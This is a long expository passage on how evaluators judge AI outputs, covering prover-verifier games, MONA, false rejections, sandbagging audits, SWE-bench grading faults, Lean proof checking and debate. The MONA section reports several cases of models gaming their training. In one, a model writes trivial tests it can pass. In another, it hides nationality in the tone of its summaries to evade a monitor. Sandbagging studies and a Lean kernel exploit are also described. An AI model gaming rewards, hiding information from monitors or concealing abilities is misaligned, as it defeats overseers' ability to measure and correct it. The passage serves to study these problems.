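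Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always scored a correct solution from the helpful prover above a wrong one, and training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

By the end of training with the harsher reward, the model had become much better at the problems, and the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the original model. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final scores of 60% with the harsher reward and 80% with the correctness reward. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

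The verifier's ability also mattered. A verifier with about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Better settings might have helped in both cases, but training with an evaluator who understands too little evidently does not guarantee clear answers.

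Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it has to keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee compared this with a version of the original game, using Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Training | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
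| Correctness only | 57.0% |
| One model, correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

The tax almost disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from making one model learn both skills at once. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They point out that the single model had no room to reason before writing its checkable solution, which may have caused much of its low score.

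A translator can help only if a checkable solution exists. Every school mathematics problem has one, but a move like AlphaGo's move 37 might not have a justification that a commentator could check in 45 seconds. A checkable solution also might not describe how the solver found its answer. That doesn't matter for checking whether the answer is right, but it does for understanding how the solver works.

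### Approving each step in advance

Limiting a system to behaviour that people understand makes more sense when the reward itself is unreliable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to do this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step for

reward now + expected later rewards,

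while MONA trains it to choose each step for

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is an evaluator's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. Ordinary training can reward a step for making a later cheat possible. MONA removes that reward, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a cheat, even one the evaluator would not have recognised.

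The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better, so choosing between the methods by training reward would have meant picking the worse one.

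In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances matched that decision only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. They described a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as financially healthy if she was Welsh, but as having worryingly little to spare if she was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap didn't affect its performance.

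In the third environment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a simple grid, and a camera ends the game after it detects one box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval must not depend on results. In the loan task, the researchers also had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on how well the copy did. The agent went back to hiding clues to nationality in its summaries, because the copy responded to their tone.

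These are small demonstrations that the researchers designed to make cheating possible. The two that use language models have only two steps, and the programming model started with instructions to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. MONA also does not prevent cheats that take a single step. For example, the programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output, and a chatbot could still flatter its user.

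### Is it worth giving up move 37?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have made move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, since people did not foresee what the move would achieve. Redmond praised the game only after AlphaGo had won it, and MONA does not let the outcome influence approval. An agent trained with MONA could still do better than one that imitates people, because an overseer can recognise a good step without being able to think of it. But the agent would have no incentive to learn excellent plans that the overseer cannot appreciate.

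Those who defend rewarding only recognisable answers argue that few tasks have a reward as reliable as the rules of Go. Where the reward may be faulty, a plan that earns a high reward but makes sense to no one could be a discovery or could exploit a mistake in the reward. People often cannot tell which, and may not even think to ask.

Developers could improve the reward instead. In the programming task, separate tests exposed the cheating immediately, without anyone having to approve steps. But a developer who has good tests can use them in training from the start, so the difficult cases are those without such tests. Adding detectors to the reward can also backfire. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails. If training penalises it whenever a scanner spots the malicious code, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses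 it.

A deeper objection is that MONA brings back the human simulator one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent that earns approval for steps that look good has a reason to make them look good. They reply that a single step is usually easier to judge than a long plan, if developers keep the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The loan results support this only in part. The overseer there was a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. It would have missed a summary that only hinted at nationality, but MONA still worked because the agent had nothing to gain from hinting.

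In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered the option of avoiding incomprehensible plans but saw a practical problem. If such plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build systems that use them, whatever the risk. A developer who avoids them loses their benefits and may not prevent the harm.

One intermediate option is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead before the approval takes over. In the box-pushing task, this tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Developers can also put more effort into the approval, for instance by asking a research team or a prediction market how useful a step will be. A team with a week to study move 37 might have approved it. A prediction market is riskier, because traders in the loan task could notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve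 the cheat.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended it mainly for future systems whose failures people could neither detect nor tolerate. Whether training on outcomes is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm is at stake. If an exploit does as much harm as a good plan does good, training on outcomes is worthwhile when more than half of the high-scoring plans that nobody understands are good. If the exploit does ten times as much harm, more than 91% of them have to be good.

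## Can false rejections hide what a model is able to do?

False rejections can make a capable model look incapable, and the resulting low score has three possible explanations, each with its own test. The model may be giving right answers that the evaluator marks as wrong. Training on those verdicts may have taught it to stop giving such answers, even though it still could. Or training may have destroyed the ability, so the model would have to learn it again.

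| What has happened | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows the ability, but the score misses it | Regrade the answers it has already given | The score rises, though the model hasn't changed |
| Training has made the model stop showing the ability | Sample many answers, or retrain briefly on a few correct examples | Right answers turn up occasionally, or come back quickly |
| Training has removed the ability | Retrain briefly on a few correct examples | Little improvement, as in a model that never had the ability |

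Regrading is the test that takes the least effort, and it accounts for most of the rise in the physics scores after the checkers were replaced. But it can only find correct answers that the model still gives.

Repeated sampling looks for answers that have become rare. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

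Suppose training has reduced how often a model gives a right answer from 60% of attempts to 1%. A single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including it. If training has reduced the rate to 0.01%, even 100 attempts have only a 1% chance of including it, so its absence is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

The gap between how often a model succeeds and how many questions it can solve at least once can be large, even when nobody has suppressed its abilities. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues found that the mid-sized model Qwen3.8-27B was right in 39% of its attempts but solved 60% of the questions at least once in four attempts. Some of those successes may be luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing ten times produces at least one right answer 94% of the time.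 Repeated sampling also needs a sound evaluator, because a checker that doesn't recognise P/(3√6) as correct will reject it on every attempt.

A handful of examples contains too little information to teach a model mathematics or programming. If brief retraining on one or two examples greatly improves a model's results, the model probably had the ability already. The model that worked out 24 for the triangle and then wrote 48 would be a good candidate for this test, since its algebra was correct.

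### How few examples restore a suppressed ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. The prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a prompt that brings it out.

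Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. To test elicitation methods, researchers needed models whose hidden abilities they could confirm. They trained language models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides little information and is easy to memorise. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

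The examples had to be good to bring the locked models up to their hidden level on every task. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B as examples, which were often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but stayed well below their hidden level on several tasks, however many examples they saw.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which gave the model no examples and only marked each of its own answers right or wrong. This often worked too, but only if the model sometimes produced a right answer to reward. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model being imitated almost never succeeded.

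In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of the problem, in which one team tried to hide models' abilities from another. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify them. It classified one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two of the five once it could also retrain them.

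Retraining on one correct example from the relevant test nevertheless restored every suppressed model to full performance. The second team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved the honest models as well. A jump in the score after retraining therefore shows that the first score understated what the model could easily do, but it doesn't show that earlier training had suppressed the ability.

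Both teams suppressed abilities on purpose, and neither used faulty grading. Taylor and colleagues warn that deliberately suppressed models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. If mistaken verdicts suppressed an ability over a long training run, recovering it might also take more than one example.

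Suppressed answers are also harder to recover when they are unfamiliar. Somebody has to supply a correct example, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that this may be impossible if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. Reinforcement learning instead requires an evaluator who recognises the right answers. If the developer uses the same evaluator whose rejections caused the problem, the new training will keep penalising those answers.

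### When a low score is reassuring

AI companies test their models for abilities that could be dangerous, including the ability to do long technical projects without supervision. Many of these evaluations are "rule-out" tests, in which a score below a threshold counts as evidence that the model lacks the ability. False rejections lower the score, which makes the model look safer than it is. In a test where a high score is reassuring, such as one that counts how often a model follows safety instructions, false rejections would make the model look less safe than it is.

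Suppose a company's threshold is 50%, and a model truly succeeds at 56% of the tasks. If the evaluator rejects 15% of the successes and accepts no failures, the measured score is

0.56 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.476.

The model scores 47.6% and passes as safe. Any model with a true success rate between 50% and about 58.8% would also pass. The company could compensate by lowering its threshold to 42.5%, but only if it knew the false rejection rate.

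Changing the judge can change whether an agent passes a fixed threshold, even when the ranking stays the same. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that two AI judges from different companies ranked the same agents in the same order, but one scored them about 11.5 points higher. Either judge could have identified the best agent. But an agent that scored 45% with the stricter judge would have scored about 56% with the other, so it would have failed a 50% threshold with one and passed with the other. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

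Counting disputed successes can greatly change a safety measurement. METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when attempts at cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, though the higher figure is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Such estimates are used in risk assessments. METR cited one of 2 hours and 42 minutes among its reasons for judging an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement. Some of the cheating was plain rule-breaking, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer, so failing it was not a false rejection. But the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on a few verdicts about the longest tasks.

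### Why OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench

OpenAI had this problem in mind when it helped create SWE-bench Verified. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for tracking severe risks from its models, used the original SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model could work autonomously. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some tasks were hard or impossible to pass, so the benchmark was "systematically underestimating" this ability.

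One task involved a report that a text-processing tool ignored one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to produce a warning that matched the expected one word for word. The maintainers had chosen the wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

The company had 93 software developers review a sample of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. These figures are probably too high, since a task was flagged if any one of three reviewers saw a serious problem. On the cleaned version, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. The cleaned version also had a larger share of easy tasks, but that can't explain the whole increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

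A weak setup can hide a model's ability as effectively as a bad test can. On an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that gave it tools and instructions. Regrading wouldn't have closed that gap, because the model never wrote the additional working solutions when it used the worse software.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the remaining tests were also flawed. At the time, it still described progress on such tasks as an important part of the framework. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

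### A near miss for Claude Opus 4.6

The reviewers in 2024 also estimated how long each task would take a developer. They judged that 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take more than an hour, and Anthropic uses these 45 for its own rule-out test. The threshold is an average of 22.5 solved tasks, or half. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, or 47.2%, according to its February 2026 system card. OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark the same month.

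A few bad tests would have been enough to change the result. If Opus 4.6 had solved two more tasks every time but the tests had always rejected those solutions, its true average would have been 23.24. If three of the tasks were impossible to pass and Anthropic had removed them, the model would have solved 21.24 of 42, or 50.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its tasks contained errors. At that rate, between two and five of the 45 tasks would contain errors.

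Nobody has published which of the 45 tasks, if any, had faulty tests. Hard tasks are probably overrepresented among those that OpenAI audited and found faulty, though this is a guess. If they are, faults in the 45 are more likely. Memorised solutions may also have made the score too high. OpenAI found that Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5, could recite one of the official solutions in detail, including a programmer's comment.

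Crossing the threshold would also have changed little. Anthropic uses this test for an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that the checkpoint requires.

The more important decision was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The automated tests were no longer reassuring on this point, because the model had passed most of their thresholds. In one test, which involved making a piece of code run faster, its best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software and 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model reached that level only with the experimental setup.

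An AI-assisted review of these tests also found grading failures. Anthropic thought they hardly mattered, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Using the best score protects well against random false rejections, since the grader will almost certainly accept at least one correct solution, but it doesn't help when a test rejects a correct solution every time. The SWE-bench result was an average, so even random rejections would have lowered it.

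Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each of them either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the replacement was likely or already possible.

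The five may well have misunderstood the question. But the system card doesn't describe a similar follow-up with the other 11, and checking only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out the ability was "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would require if the model had crossed the threshold.

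### Failures that regrading won't fix

The employees' doubts were mostly about problems that a better answer key would not fix. They reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new and missed the consequences of changes that no test covered. A model may be able to do each part of a job and still be too unreliable to do the whole job.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this kind of unreliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

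The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success over several tries was enough. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up quickly, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

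Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries. The failures are real, but they are more frequent than they would be on easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

The score that matters for safety depends on the danger. Someone who wants to misuse a model and can recognise a good answer may need it to succeed only once in a hundred attempts, so an average score understates the risk. A model meant to replace a researcher has to succeed at nearly every step, so a high score for occasional success is misleading.

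High corrected scores can also mislead people about how well a model will do a different kind of work. After their audit, Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of a type that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. The agents made much less progress than they had in mathematics, and by September 2026 they had not fully solved any of the problems. GPT-5.6-Sol had scored close to 90% on most of the corrected benchmarks, but every question in those benchmarks had a definite, known answer.

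## How can one tell a better answer from a mistake?

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, an evaluator needs other evidence that a surprising output is correct. The best evidence would not depend on the evaluator's beliefs.

### Outcomes and experiments

When programs learned games by self-play, the rules determined who won, so the results could separate better moves from mistakes. Experiments can do the same for claims about nature, as they did for Krenn's strange optical design. They can also show that the accepted answer was wrong.

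The accepted shape of a protein is often partly an interpretation. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. Where the map is blurred, they can put part of the molecule in the wrong place.

DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 it took part in CASP, a blind contest to predict unpublished protein structures. The organisers passed some of its predictions to laboratories that had been unable to solve those structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) report that the predictions helped to solve four of them and helped one laboratory correct a structure it had already solved. If the uncorrected structure had been used as the answer key, AlphaFold would have lost points for a part it had predicted correctly.

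The laboratory could use the prediction only to see where to look again, and needed the experimental data to determine whether the prediction was right. AlphaFold is sometimes wrong even when its confidence score is high, and a crystal may hold a protein in just one of several shapes it can take, so a mismatch does not always mean that somebody made a mistake.

### An algorithm that nobody can test by running it

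On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet all of a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes up to 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis, so an evaluator who took it as settled would have rejected any algorithm that contradicted it.

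Up to a constant factor in the exponent, the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm grows like

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*).

The factor after *n* eventually falls below any *c*, which is all a refutation requires, but it falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so only a proof, never an experiment, can show that the algorithm beats brute force.

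Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself. He accepted the result quickly even though he starts reading any new proof by assuming it is wrong, according to Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). By the time he wrote, OpenAI had posted a version in Lean, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two other researchers had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow does not say which of these influenced him most.

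A machine-checked proof can show that a result is true without helping anyone understand it. Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a proof, then having nothing to say when an advisor asked for the intuition behind it.

### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, a program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its statement in words to its effect on a benchmark score. Somebody translates the problem into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and other software adds up the results. The kernel checks the proof only against the Lean statement, so if the translation is wrong, even a perfect kernel can give the wrong verdict on the original problem.

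One problem in ProverBench, a collection for testing AI provers, concerns the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. It gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1, this formula gives *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The problem's source had swapped *x* and *u*. The correct formula gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, which makes both sides 16. The Lean version kept the swapped formula, so even a model that understands the equation perfectly cannot prove the statement and scores zero.

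Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. So that every calculation has a result, Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one without getting an error message.

Other mistranslations make a problem too easy. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of a formal version of problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind.

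Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Only 398 of these came with a machine-checkable certificate that a statement was unprovable or empty. Half of the 398 were in ProverBench, and the total counts some problems several times because the versions overlap, so it can't be used as an error rate for the benchmarks. The results still show that formal benchmarks need auditing too. The researchers also corrected 20 statements with certified faults. Two AI provers that had each solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores.

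Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Szeider read the formal statement of the 3-SAT result the day after the announcement and found that it correctly states what OpenAI meant, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

A result labelled "checked in Lean" may not have had its main theorem checked. On 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with some Lean code, and warns that many of these still need systematic tests. According to a passage from that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question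 in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have accepted the paper's main result based on a proof of a different one.

Press announcements need the same care. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that a public Lean proof means nobody has to take a company's word for the mathematics. But the published result about the equations of fluid flow was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

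### When the checker itself is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report.

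The bug let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that even Comparator, a tool designed to resist cheating, did not prevent this. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have the bug, but someone could have written a proof that exploited both this bug and a different one in nanoda.

Lean's developers responded by making it easy to run a proof through several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them in Lean under close human supervision and proved it consistent. Another is a translation of that kernel into Rust, made because the two languages' compilers are unlikely to contain the same bug.

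Such bugs matter most in training, where a model can earn rewards by finding them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an earlier Lean bug. For a published theorem, though, Epoch AI is probably right to expect false acceptances to be very rare and fairly easy to recognise (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

### Correct ideas without a formal proof

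Evaluators who accept only formal proofs will reject correct ideas that nobody has formalised. In an 18-page proof, an OpenAI model settled Erdős's question of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

A zero on Epoch AI's new benchmark can mean that the model had no idea how to solve the problem, or that it ran out of money before finishing the Lean code. The benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and a model must produce a Lean proof or disproof of each for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, each for more than $300.

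Mistakes get through more easily without formalisation. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the release that some unformalised results "could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

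Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is a minimum, since nobody could have read all the papers carefully in a day. Dismissing the other 719 because of these three would be just as wrong.

Human mathematicians make such mistakes too. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Reviewers had accepted those papers and were right about the theorem.

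### Taking a second look

Most outputs will never be tested by experiment or formally proved, so developers have to decide which verdicts to recheck. Rechecking only the rejected answers, as TinyV does, takes little compute, but whether it helps depends on the model.

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A second reviewer then rereads the rejected answers and accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a strong model and from a weak one.

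| Right answers out of 1,000 | Right answers restored | Wrong answers newly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 72 | 10 |
| 200 | 18 | 40 |

When rechecking rejected answers, the same reviewer corrects seven mistakes for each new one they make with the strong model, but makes more than two new mistakes for each one they correct with the weak model. Anyone who rechecks rejected answers should therefore also spot-check accepted ones, particularly early in training, when the model is usually wrong.

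AI systems are more useful for finding suspicious cases than for judging them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for mismatches between problems stated in words and their Lean versions, using 92 problems with known faults. It found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person checking the warnings would have to read about four to find one real fault, which is still much better than reading everything. If the warnings had gone straight into the benchmark as corrections, most of the changes would have damaged sound problems.

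Even experts who are paid and given time can find it hard to decide whether to accept an answer. In the First Proof project, mathematicians met for two days to grade AI answers to ten research problems, though reviewing a typical paper takes half a year or more. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some answers were so close to this standard that the best system's score is "six or seven" out of ten.

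### Why nine judges may count as two

Agreement among several models looks like an inexpensive substitute for experts, but models trained on similar text make similar mistakes. A common formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between them. The study cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which nine leading judges were worth about two votes, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

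Whether judges err independently matters a lot when an answer is surprising. Suppose an answer has only a 1% chance of being right, and each judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four, so nine multiply them by 4⁹, or about 262,000, and the answer is almost certainly right. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and their nine acceptances are only as informative as two independent ones, the factor is 16 and the chance that the answer is right is only about 14%. Shared mistakes also make nine rejections of an answer that is probably right weaker evidence than they seem.

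Agreement between models is more convincing when they have not seen each other's work and the answer is hard to reach by accident. Two models that both answer "yes" may be guessing, while two that both calculate 7,316 have probably either done the problem correctly or made the same common mistake, such as forgetting to divide by two when finding the area of a triangle. Asking the models to use different methods makes a shared mistake less likely.

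Correlated models can still help one another. In First Proof, the best system used the same ChatGPT model as a rival that solved four or five problems, but it could also consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The consultations may not explain the whole difference in results, because the systems also differed in other ways. In some cases, the models cost almost $1,000 to run and still reached a wrong answer.

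### Letting someone argue for the answer

An evaluator who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge one point in it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case. When Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's formula because it looked different from the sum in the answer key, a defender could have asked it to try *n* = 4 in both. If the formula had been wrong, an opponent could have named a value of *n* for which the two differed. Omni-Judge would have needed only arithmetic to check either point.

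Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two models that had the text argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These judges lacked information, which is different from being confident of something false, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a debate would have persuaded Redmond to like move 37. The move's merits also might not have come down to any single point that he could check.

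An AI critic with no opposing model is riskier for unfamiliar answers. OpenAI researchers (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. An evaluator who already finds a solution odd will easily believe in an invented flaw. A system that uses AI critics should therefore have another model defend the solution, and should ask the critic for an input on which the code fails.

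### Accept, reject or wait

After all this, the evaluator may still be unsure. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and *H* the harm if it is wrong. Acting is better than refusing if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Suppose an AI recommends an unusual combination of drugs, and the patient's doctors think the advice has a 90% chance of being right. Following it would help the patient recover slightly sooner if it is right, a benefit of 1, but would cause a harm of 20 if it is wrong. The expected benefit is 0.9 and the expected harm is 2, so the doctors should refuse, even though the advice is probably right. To justify following it, they would need to be more than 20/21 (about 95%) sure.

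They could also check first. A perfect check would let them act only when the advice is right, which is worth *pB* minus the resources spent on checking. Checking is better than acting or refusing straight away when those resources are worth less than both *pB* and (1 − *p*)*H*.

| Chance that the advice is right | Best choice without a check | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Refuse | 0.5 |
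| 90% | Refuse | 0.9 |
| 99% | Act | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | Act | 0.02 |

Checking is most useful when an answer is probably right but not quite safe enough to use, as many good unfamiliar answers from a strong model will be. An imperfect check can be enough. If a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right, and a specialist approves 90% of right recommendations and 5% of wrong ones, approval raises that chance to 99.4%, well above the threshold for using it. This assumes that the specialist's mistakes are independent of whatever caused the AI's.

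Mathematicians have long been willing to wait for a proof to be checked. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow wrote that the October manuscripts, "if they hold up", brought more progress to theoretical computer science than the previous three decades. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument needed repairs and grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal verification was finished only in November 2026.

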